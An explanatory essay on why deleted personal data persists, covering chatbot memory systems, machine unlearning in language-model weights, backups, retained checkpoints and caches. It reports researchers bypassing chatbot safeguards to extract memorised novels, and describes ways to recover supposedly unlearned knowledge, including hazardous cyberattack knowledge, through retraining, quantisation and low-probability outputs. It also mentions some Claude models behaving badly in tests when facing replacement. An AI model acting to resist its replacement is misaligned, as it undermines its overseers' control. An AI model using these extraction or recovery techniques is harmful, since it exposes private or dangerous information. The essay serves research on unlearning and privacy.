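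In most of these systems, the request to forget changed nothing in the store. The simplest one saved "please forget this" as another message. Another compressed each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edited them. A third deleted records, but with one of the underlying models it also removed facts nobody had asked it to remove, including the user's street address. These failures resemble those of a database that keeps deleted records, but faster cleanup would not fix them because the delete command either never reached the store or named the wrong records.

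One result does match the storage problem. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, the two stronger models gave the new fact in at least 62% of cases with every memory system. But the old fact was still in the store, and trick questions often elicited it.

Commercial assistants have similar trouble. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it came up again in the next exchange. In Microsoft's Copilot, she deleted a fact from the list of saved memories, but the assistant found it again in the chat history. Much as with Cassandra's returning machine, the fact survives in a second store, and the assistant could save it again if it ever draws new memories from that history. With Google's Gemini, she deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's replies still revealed the location.

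Her remedy, a system called DeLLM, records the lineage of each reply, meaning the earlier messages the model received before answering. A request to delete one message then also deletes every reply that drew on it, directly or through other replies. This would delete most of a conversation if the model always saw all of it, so DeLLM gives the model only the five most relevant messages.

Ohrimenko tested this on 100 invented people, each with one fact to delete. Two small OpenAI models with an ordinary memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about the deleted facts. With DeLLM, both answered 2.5%, close to the 1–2% they got by guessing without any memory, and they still answered nearly every question about the remaining facts. The short context lowered accuracy on a separate test of recall by five points for one model and seven for the other. DeLLM may only mark messages as unavailable,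 so physical deletion would still be a separate job. But lineage is a storage remedy that clearly carries over to assistants' memories, because the software that assembles each prompt can log what it includes.

DeLLM can't trace connections between a user's own messages. Somebody who deletes "I live in Paris" may also have written "I usually run next to river Seine", and neither message was made from the other. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. In one, the user wants the assistant to forget that the company has hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. This isn't stated in any other message, but it can be worked out by combining a contract, a company filing, some dinner plans and a staff list.

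Zhang and colleagues first deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything the system had made from it. A model given all the remaining related messages still worked out 85–99% of the secrets. Next, they had a model choose ten more messages to delete from the twenty that best matched the request. That left 39–76% of the secrets recoverable, although deleting the right three messages would have been enough, on average, to protect a secret. The main weakness was the search for candidates, which looked for messages similar to the request and found only about half of the revealing ones. Databases have the same inference problem when an area code is deleted but the city remains, but here nobody has written down the dependencies. It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers planted about eight revealing messages for each secret.

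In the simplest memory system, the assistant's own search missed 5–9% of the secrets that the model could work out from the messages still in memory before any deletion, and 76–82% after the cleanup. The cleanup had removed the messages that were easiest to find, so when the assistant could no longer answer, its memory often still held enough to work out the secret.

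## Removing information from a model's weights

A chatbot's memory may handle requests to forget badly, but it stores the epilepsy patient's words as text that a program can find. The AI developer's model has no such text to delete, because training used the patient's words to adjust weights that many other passages also shaped.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or fragment, a layer passes the next layer a representation, a list of a few thousand numbers. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely held account of how facts enter these representations. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works somewhat like a lookup table. Its first set of weights turns the incoming numbers into a "key", and its second set turns the key into a "value" that carries related knowledge. After "The capital of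 France is", such values make "Paris" more likely as the next word.

Engineers can find roughly where a model stores a fact. In a method called causal tracing, they run the model on a question it answers correctly, then add noise to the question so that the answer goes wrong. Next they restore the original numbers in one part of the model at a time, and the parts where this brings back the right answer matter most for the fact. But tracing only narrows the location to a layer or a component of one. Even in a fairly small model, that component can contain more than a hundred million weights, and the model uses them for every other text too. Fang and colleagues use tracing to choose which layers to change, and then need a second technique to limit the damage to everything else those layers do.

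*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for larger models than the ones they trained, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the text developers train it on. In their experiments, models memorised individual examples until they reached their capacity, then began to generalise, relying on patterns that many texts share. Such a pattern has no single source that a developer could delete.

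### Passages that models can repeat

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. Researchers measure memorisation through extraction, so they can miss text that a model stores but nobody has extracted. In the standard test, they give the model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words), since a much shorter match could be a coincidence.

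Some models pass this test for whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested open-weight models on 200 books and found that memorization varied greatly between models and between books. In the most extreme case, they got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, over 300 pages, in one continuous run.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures do not rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. All four models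 now have successors. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, so a refusal is poor evidence about what the weights contain.

A more dramatic result is disputed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over a hundred attempts at each excerpt, and that the summaries may have leaked some of the wording. He accepts the long passages as genuine, and the longest exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports his objection to the headline figure. When they trained on one novelist and tested on others, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only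 5.6% of that, or roughly 3% of the book, came from passages of 50 words or more. For the children's novel *Coraline*, though, such passages from GPT-4o covered 69% of the book.

Famous books appear on the web many times, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. It is much less likely to memorise the patient's post, even if a few copies exist. But a model can learn that she has epilepsy without storing her sentences, and a test that looks for matching text would miss that.

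It is also unclear when a memorised passage counts as being "in" the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, point out that weights store statistical relationships, and that whether a model outputs a given text is often a matter of probability. They expect US copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

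### What would count as unlearning

Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, because the starting weights are random and so, usually, is the order of the texts. That is why exact unlearning compares probability distributions rather than individual numbers:

Pr[U(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D∖D_f) ∈ S], for every S

D is the training set, D_f is the forget set, and D∖D_f is D without the forget set. A is the training procedure, and A(D) is the weights it produces from D. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes those weights and the forget set and returns new weights. S is any set of possible weights, such as all the weights that would make the model complete the patient's sentence about her seizure. Pr is the probability over the random choices in both procedures.

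Approximate unlearning, in its formal version, allows a small gap:

Pr[U(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖D_f) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between them, and δ (delta) adds a small fixed allowance. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. Suppose 2 in 1,000 retrained models would complete the patient's sentence by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, at most 2.3 in 1,000 unlearned models may do so.

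*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all the methods with proven guarantees of this sort were made for simpler models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and that these methods don't transfer easily to models that generate text. In a language model, "approximate unlearning" usually means a method supported only by test results, with no proven ε or δ.

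Retraining a large model from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 500 years, and 10,000 such chips would take about 18 days. Leaving out one forum post barely reduces that work, and the developer must then repeat all the later fine-tuning. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could collect deletion requests and retrain for many people at once, but everyone would then have to wait for the next run.

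### Three ways to adjust the weights

The cheaper methods take the trained model and train it a little more. Most of them minimise a sum of two terms,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is high while the model still handles the forget set well, and L_retain is high if the model gets worse on a sample of other text, called the retain set. The number α sets the balance between them.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses the direction of ordinary training, so that each step makes the passages in the forget set less likely:

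L_forget = E[log p_θ(x)]

Here x is a passage from the forget set, p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives it with weights θ, and E is the average over the forget set. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method can always reduce L_forget by making the passage less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it, and the damage spreads to the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a benchmark in which gradient ascent destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness without a retain term and 18% of it with one.

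*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, puts a floor under the loss. It adapts a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the better answer and treats each passage in the forget set as the worse one:

L_forget = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (p_θ(x) / p_orig(x))^β)]

Here, p_orig(x) is the probability that the original model gave the passage, and β controls how quickly the method eases off. As the passage becomes less likely, the ratio approaches zero and so does the loss. With β = 1, the first step pushes as hard as gradient ascent. Once the passage is a hundred times less likely than it was, the push has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength. As β approaches zero, the easing off disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

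Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes what happens inside the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove knowledge that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It works on the representations in a few chosen layers:

L = E_forget[‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[‖h_θ(x) − h_orig(x)‖²]

Here h_θ(x) is the representation of the text x in the model being modified, and h_orig(x) is its representation in the original model. The vector u is a fixed list of random numbers, c sets its size, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists. The first term pulls the representation of forbidden text towards random noise, so later layers receive little usable information. The second keeps the representation of other text close to the original.

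The goal is to match the retrained model, but none of these formulas includes it. A model that had never seen the patient's post would give her sentence about the same probability as a similar sentence from a stranger. Gradient ascent and NPO can push that probability far lower, and RMU scrambles it. All three make the text harder to produce, but that doesn't make the model what it would have been without her post.

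### How removed knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as removed when the model's weights no longer depend on it. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact has been removed, the weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been the other year. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

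Nobody can calculate how much information about a fact remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers estimated it with an experiment. They chose sets of facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If it answered those correctly, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning, because the retraining had not supplied them.

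The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models, once retrained, scored at least 88% as well on the held-out questions as the original model did after the same retraining. Because the questions were multiple choice, guessing explains some of that score, but not most of it. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test, RMU was applied until accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, and the supposedly removed facts still came back.

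The results were different for facts added by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the model's accuracy on invented birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so little was recovered beyond what guessing would give. After RMU, retraining recovered most of the accuracy.

Retraining can restore unlearned information even when the retraining text doesn't come from the forget set. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a model fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. Training it on other facts about those ten, such as their birthplaces, did little to restore the names. Training it on questions with the same wording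 about different authors ("What is the full name of the author born in Taipei…?") brought the names back. When the unlearning used gradient ascent at one setting, the other facts recovered nothing even after many steps, while the questions with the same wording needed only a few.

They attribute this to the form of the sentences. Questions with the same wording produce similar representations and push the weights in similar directions, so training on one undoes the suppression of another. They rewrote the forget set in many different forms before unlearning, which made the names much harder to restore. The finding suggests that a company could restore the patient's story by fine-tuning the model on other people's posts beginning "I had a seizure at work". That is a guess, because the model had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning on text in a very uniform style.

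A third route involves no training at all. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. In the basic version,

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where w is a weight, N the number of bits per weight, max|w| the largest weight in the group, and Δ the gap between neighbouring permitted values. If the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, the gap is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.318. Both round to 0.3, so quantisation cancels the change.

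Zhang and colleagues found that quantising a model can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. With methods that include a retain term, models kept an average of 21% of that knowledge before quantisation and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. In one test on the Harry Potter novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%. This happens because developers change the weights only slightly during unlearning, to avoid harming the model. The unlearning benchmarks used learning rates, which scale each change to the weights, of at most 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B reached 0.0003 in ordinary training. Larger changes to selected parts of the model reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings. People often quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so they could undo unlearning without knowing it had been done.

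### Changing what is harder to restore

Retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned can revive others that are unrelated. To find out why, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined the model's representations of the forget set. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in these representations. Unlearning mainly changed those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change.

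Many texts share the dominant directions, so a few examples are enough to restore them for all. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the representations along that direction, T the number of retraining steps, and c a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The researchers therefore remove the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the method has to change the minor ones.

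The original model scored 57.6% on questions about cyberattacks, where guessing gives about 25%. RMU cut the score to 28.7%, but retraining brought it back to 54.6%. Adding the new technique to RMU barely helped, as retraining still raised the score to 53.9%. The best result came from combining the new technique with two other recent ones, one of which also avoids dominant directions. That combination scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after retraining, and the model lost little general knowledge. With only the other two techniques, the score after retraining was 37.2%. The improvement is real, but Xiao and colleagues measured it against the kind of retraining the method was built to resist.

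### Private details at the bottom of the list

Unlike the patient's case, most unlearning research isn't about personal information. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model on these details, used five methods to make it unlearn some of them, and then tried to recover those details.

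Quantisation restored very little, but a second test showed that information remained in the model. After one form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when the researchers examined the probabilities it gave to letters and digits, the correct character was often the *least* likely. The method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the list, where they were as easy to pick out as at the top, and up to 97% of the postcodes could be recovered this way.

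An ordinary chatbot user can't see these probabilities in full, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. The result also weakens the evidence that gradient ascent removed the birthdays Deeb and Roger invented. Retraining didn't recover them, but another kind of test might have. A failed attempt at recovery shows only that one method didn't work, so it is hard to prove that a developer has removed anything.

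### Tests that make unlearning look better than it is

Studies disagree partly because they measure forgetting differently. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for models that handle both images and text, and found that many use the same examples the model was trained to forget. A model may fail to name the Tokyo Tower in the photographs used for that training but still recognise it in others.

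Many benchmarks also teach the model invented facts by fine-tuning, then have it unlearn them. In side-by-side trials, models lost these facts much faster than facts from their original training. This is expected because a developer can remove fine-tuned facts without losing any earlier knowledge by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. For facts from the original training, Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting them means losing some other knowledge too. The private-information study and the experiment with invented authors both used fine-tuned facts, so removing a post that the model saw during its original training is probably harder than their results suggest.

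Comparisons between methods can also be misleading because most benchmarks give every method the same settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat a variant of gradient ascent, but at 0.00005 the order reversed. Chew and colleagues re-tested nine methods on real landmarks, people and other subjects, using new test questions and settings tuned for each method. In one model, RMU cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures from 75% to 5%, but accuracy on the same kind of questions in text alone fell only from 80% to 74%. The old and simple combination of gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set performed best in that model, although it also lowered accuracy on some of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

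### Removing data and preventing an answer

Bogen and colleagues argue that even if all these difficulties disappeared and the developer could retrain cheaply, retraining often wouldn't give people what they want from unlearning, because removing data from a model and preventing an output are separate aims. A model retrained without any document containing a particular phone number can still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It may also guess the patient's epilepsy from the name of her medication, and nobody would want the developer to delete the general medical knowledge behind that guess.

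A user can also put the fact in the prompt. If somebody pastes in the blogger's retelling of the patient's story, or the chatbot finds it through a web search, the model can discuss her seizure as though the post had never been removed from its weights.

The developer could try to prevent this by removing more. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. If the developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him, photographs of children in Spiderman costumes remain. Deleting everything related to him might mean removing comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue.

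Suppression leaves the information in place, as ChatGPT's name filter did, and sometimes needs that information to work. A filter that blocks Spiderman must be able to recognise him. A filter for the patient's story would need a description of it, so the company would have to keep a record of what it was trying to hide. Bogen and colleagues don't dismiss suppression. Whether it is enough depends on the law in question and on how hard it is to get round. A good filter may serve the patient better than retraining if she mainly wants to keep strangers from learning of her epilepsy from a chatbot, but it may not be enough if she has a right to have her data erased.

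### A tombstone without a merge

Suppressed knowledge in a model is much like a database record hidden by a tombstone, a marker that the record has been deleted. The database erases the record later, when it merges its files, but as with ChatGPT's blocked names, no later step erases the knowledge from the model. Whether the suppression works can also depend on how a question is worded or whether it comes with a picture.

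Routine maintenance of a model, such as fine-tuning or quantisation, can even bring suppressed information back. The problem with logical deletion, that the data can still be recovered, is therefore worse in a model than in a database. Until an approximate method withstands attacks its designers did not anticipate, a developer who wants the patient's post out of the weights has to retrain the model without it. Retraining is affordable only with preparation, such as training parts of the model on separate shards of the data.

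## Backups, saved checkpoints and what happens on restore

A developer who retrains a model without the epilepsy patient's post will probably still have the old weights and an archived copy of the training text. Similarly, the forum has erased the post from its database and every replica, but last month's backups still contain it.

### Why it is hard to cut one record out of a backup

A full backup copies everything in a database. Making one every night takes a lot of time and space, so operators usually make full backups at intervals and, in between, incremental backups that record only the changes. For example, to restore the database to its state on Thursday, the software loads Sunday's full backup and replays the changes from Monday to Thursday. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe this arrangement as typical.

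The backups in such a chain depend on each other, so if the software deleted Sunday's backup when it expired, Monday's changes would have nothing to build on. Veeam's *Retention Policy for Archived Backups*, a manual for a backup product, describes how the product instead rebuilds the full backup when its oldest restore point expires. A single forum post may be in the full backup and again in each incremental backup that followed an edit to it.

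Many operators also make their backups unchangeable for a fixed period to protect them from ransomware. Attackers encrypt a company's data and demand money for the key, and they try to destroy the backups too, because a company with good backups can refuse to pay. Since even an administrator can't alter these backups, an attacker who steals the administrator's password can't either, but this also means that nobody can remove the patient's post from them until the period ends.

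Data can sometimes be deleted directly from a backup. In *Removing data from backups*, the University of Warwick offers to remove single files from every saved version of a shared drive, but warns that this may not work for records inside a database. Backups in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, are files that cannot be changed, so they have to be replaced instead. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) loaded a backup onto a new server, deleted the data there and made a new backup to replace the old one. This took about 24 minutes for 36 million posts (33 gigabytes) from the programming site Stack Overflow, half for loading and half for saving.

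That is tolerable for one backup, but a forum of the same size with 90 nightly backups would need 36 hours. It could handle many requests in one pass, since nearly all the time goes into copying, but it would still have to rewrite every backup repeatedly. For this reason, advisers told companies for years to leave such backups alone, according to the Danish law firm NJORD Law. They considered one record waiting to expire a smaller risk than a backup that turns out to be corrupt when the company needs it.

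### Letting backups expire

The usual compromise is to delete the post from live systems at once and let the old backups expire on schedule. If the forum has to restore a backup, it repeats the deletions it has made since that backup was made.

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues give Facebook's limits as of 2020. A deletion should finish within 90 days, and the data may then stay in backups for up to 90 more. Most deletions finish within a day, and the long limit leaves room for technical failures and for accounts with years of posts, a few of which take even longer. If the forum adopted these limits, a request might go like this:

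- Day 0: The patient asks the forum to delete her post. That night's backup still contains it.
- Day 1: The forum deletes the post from its database and adds it to a list of deletions. New backups no longer contain it.
- Day 40: Ransomware encrypts the database. The attackers have had access since day 1, so the forum trusts only older backups. It restores the one from day 0, and the post is back. Before reopening the site, the forum works through its list and deletes the post again.
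- Day 90: The backup from day 0 expires, and the forum overwrites it.

If the first deletion had taken the full 90 days, the post could have stayed in backups until day 180.

Google Cloud, which stores data for other companies, commits to the same total of 180 days. It aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, and may then wait up to 30 days in case the request was a mistake. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request. Google makes full and incremental backups in daily, weekly and monthly cycles, which it designs so that deleted data expire from the backups within six months of the request. It can sometimes make backup data unreadable sooner by destroying an encryption key.

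Companies could keep backups for less time, but they would lose some protection against their own mistakes. In July 2018, Facebook's developers looked into users' reports and discovered that a bug, which had first appeared 100 days earlier, had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. By then some of the backups they needed had expired, so some of the data were lost for good. The recovery took 70 days and involved more than ten engineering teams, partly because nothing in the backups showed which deleted pieces belonged to the same video.

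### A list of what was deleted

Some organisations skip the last step of the compromise and have no process to stop deleted data from returning when they reinstall a backup, according to *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a summary of the regulators' findings by the law firm Reed Smith. Denmark's data protection authority asks about this in an inspection questionnaire, *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg*. It also asks how the organisation protects the log of deletions that it would need to run again. The forum, for example, has to keep its list of deletions outside the database. Otherwise, restoring the backup from day 0 would also restore the list from day 0, which doesn't include the patient's post.

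The list would also preserve much of what the patient wanted erased if an entry gave her name and the subject of her post. Sun and colleagues report that in 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

Random identifiers reduce this problem. If the database gave the post a random number when she wrote it, the list needs only that number and a date. Someone who steals the list learns nothing from the number unless they also have a backup that contains the post. Once the last such backup has expired, the number no longer matches any stored copy of the post, and the forum can delete the entry from the list. Like a Cassandra tombstone, the entry has to outlast every copy that could restore the record, including any forgotten backup disk.

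Some databases have no random number to use. Sun and colleagues describe the Danish taxi company Taxa, which identified customers by phone number, and the French retailer Carrefour, which used email addresses. Both had trouble deleting these identifiers, and regulators did not accept the database's design as an excuse. Such a company can put a hash of the phone number on its list. After a restore, it hashes every number in the database and looks for matches. But Danish phone numbers have eight digits, so a thief who got the list could hash all 100 million possibilities in under a minute and recover the real numbers. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as long as the company stores the key separately.

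### What regulators accept

In *Backups and the right to be forgotten in the GDPR*, published the year the regulation took effect, Politou, Michota and colleagues (2018) compared its erasure requirements with the backup and archiving procedures in security standards, and identified organisational and business problems as well as technical ones in reconciling the two. The following year, *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* predicted that engineers asked to erase data from backups would probably answer that "this cannot be done" without redeveloping the system from scratch. The GDPR requires erasure, but it also lists the ability to restore personal data quickly after an incident among its security measures.

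Regulators differ on whether deletion from backups can wait. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts a delay. Its *Right to erasure* requires an organisation to put the backup data "beyond use", which means holding them only until it replaces the backup on an established schedule. The organisation must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the data. TechTarget, a trade publication, reports that the French regulator takes a similar position and wants people to know how long the backup will last. The Danish regulator, by contrast, requires deletion from backups where it is technically possible. For California, BCLP's *When honoring a right to be forgotten request* concludes that a business can probably delay deletion until it next uses the backup for a regular business purpose.

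Poland's regulator, UODO, is the strictest. Its *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) states that organisations must delete the data from backups too. UODO notes that the GDPR lists the permitted reasons for refusing erasure, and that being unable to remove a single record is not one of them. It cites the Polish digital ministry's advice to restore the backup, delete the record and back up again, which the ministry admits is rather time-consuming.

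UODO's reading is closer to the text of Article 17. But if companies followed it for every request, they would constantly rewrite the copies they depend on in an emergency. The British approach seems more sensible for a backup that nobody reads and that has a fixed end date.

The EDPB has not settled how organisations should handle erasure in backups. In its February 2026 review of how organisations handle erasure, half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for erasure requests in backups and relied on overwriting or on general retention periods, which varied widely. One authority found organisations deleting data in stages over such long periods that it was hard to tell whether they had acted "without undue delay", as Article 17 requires. Other organisations had found ways to edit their backups, for example by replacing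 personal data with random characters.

The EDPB broadly supports the compromise. It says an organisation with good reason not to edit its backups should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. But it has not defined "without undue delay" for backups, saying only that it may consider issuing guidance. So a forum that lets backups expire after 90 days would probably satisfy the British regulator, but the Polish one might object.

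### Archived training sets

An AI developer's archive of training text serves a different purpose from a backup. Tech Monitor, a technology site, explains that organisations make backups to restore whole systems, and archives to keep individual items that people can search for and delete. The developer keeps its training text to train on it again. It therefore can't claim to have put the text beyond use, so the leniency regulators show towards backups shouldn't apply.

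Finding the patient's post in the archive may be harder for the developer than deleting it, which is an ordinary file operation. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photos from the web without tagging who was in them. When Europeans asked it to delete their photos, it told them to send in a picture so it could search for matches. According to Sun and colleagues, several regulators fined the company more than €40 million in total, partly because of this.

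If the developer doesn't clean the archive, its next model will train on the post again, just as restoring a backup brings back deleted data unless the deletions are re-applied. As with backups, the remedy is to run the deletion list against the data, in this case before every training run. The forum could drop an entry once the last backup with the post had expired, but the developer has to keep its list for as long as it trains models, because a training archive has no expiry date and a later web crawl may bring in another copy. An identifier from the old archive won't match a newly crawled copy, so the list also needs a fingerprint of the text, though an exact fingerprint will miss even a slightly altered copy.

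### Old checkpoints

Some checkpoints exist only to protect a training run against a crash, and the developer can delete them when the run ends. The developer has reasons to keep a released model's final weights longer, for instance to go back to them if the next version behaves badly. Such a rollback would bring back the patient's post, just as restoring a backup does.

A developer can't easily repair this afterwards. The forum can delete the post from a restored database in moments, but the developer would have to run unlearning again on a restored model, and the methods that need little compute mostly suppress knowledge instead of removing it. The developer also can't load the checkpoint, delete the post and save a clean version, as Sun and colleagues did with an Elasticsearch backup. An output filter outside the model would survive the rollback, but the only sure way to remove the post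 from a saved checkpoint is to delete the whole checkpoint.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It is concerned about retiring models because some users are attached to particular ones, researchers want to study old ones, and some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the promise a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Other labs may still keep their old weights without having promised to.

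The commitment has no stated exception for erasure requests. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should break the commitment if a model proves dangerous enough, because someone might steal the weights. The case for breaking it to protect privacy would usually be weaker, since that would mean destroying a whole model over a few people's data. But a voluntary promise can't override a legal duty to erase.

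It is worth comparing these weights with a backup that is waiting to expire. In 2012, before the GDPR, the ICO listed safeguards for data that an organisation has put beyond use, which Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) summarised. Assuming that the weights contain somebody's personal data at all, the comparison looks like this:

| Safeguard | Backup waiting to expire | Weights Anthropic preserves |
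|---|---|---|
| No intention to use the data | Met, except in an emergency | Not met: the company wants to be able to offer old models again |
| No access for other organisations | Normally met | Met for the weights themselves, if the company keeps them in-house |
| Appropriate security | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the company |
| A commitment to delete permanently when feasible | Met by the expiry date | Not met: the commitment is to keep them |

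Anthropic has already acted on the possibility of bringing old models back. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot.

### Replacing models as a form of expiry

Developers regularly replace their models, which could in principle remove old data much as rotating backups does. Removing data this way would work better than today's approximate unlearning, and the developer was going to pay for the training anyway.

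This works only if the developer first removes the post, and any copies it can find, from the training data. The new model must also start from random weights. If the developer continues training the old model, or trains the new one on the old one's answers, some of the post's influence may carry over. The developer must also take the old model out of service and delete its weights. Anthropic's promise rules out deleting the weights, and the company hasn't fully taken Opus 3 out of service. The promise also doesn't address whether Anthropic keeps deleted user data out of later training, which would matter more to most people than what happens to old weights.

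Suppose the patient's request arrives the day after a developer has fixed the data for its next model. If training and testing take six months and the model then stays in service for 22 months, as Opus 3 did after its release in March 2024, the post remains in use for 28 months. Google Cloud's limit is about six months, and Google commits to it in advance, whereas a developer usually decides when to retire a model based on cost and competition.

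Regulators tolerate delays in deleting backups because the data sit unread until they expire. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that is due to be replaced, because the public uses it every day until then. Replacement can still complete a deletion if the developer sets a date for it and meets the other conditions, but in the meantime the patient needs some other protection, such as a filter on the model's answers.

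## Caches, mirrors and copies held by other people

Replacing a model or letting a backup expire works because one organisation controls both the old copy and the new one. The epilepsy patient's post also exists in copies that the forum controls only partly or not at all. Cached copies are the easiest of these to delete, although Facebook took more than three years to do so reliably.

### Why a cache serves deleted files

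The forum pays a content delivery network (CDN), a company with servers in many cities, to speed up its pages. When someone in Madrid opens the photo attached to the patient's post, the CDN's Madrid server fetches the file from the forum, passes it on and keeps a copy. It sends that copy to the next reader without contacting the forum. This saves time and traffic, but it also means the server can keep sending the photo after the forum deletes the original.

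One remedy is to give each file an expiry time, after which the cache must check with the forum before serving the file again. Shorter times mean more checks. If the CDN has 200 servers, a popular photo causes at most 200 checks a day with an expiry time of one day, and up to 288,000 with an expiry time of one minute.

The other remedy is a purge, a command to every cache to delete the file immediately. The forum has to delete the original first, or the next reader's request will put the file back in the cache. A purge can miss a server that is offline, and it doesn't reach the copies in readers' browsers. A careful site uses a purge for speed and also sets an expiry time to remove copies the purge misses.

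Some caches follow a weaker rule and drop a file only when nobody has requested it for a while. A reader's comment on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, explains that a photo people keep looking at may never expire under this rule. If the limit is five days and somebody opens the photo on the fourth, the count starts again.

### Deleted photos on Facebook

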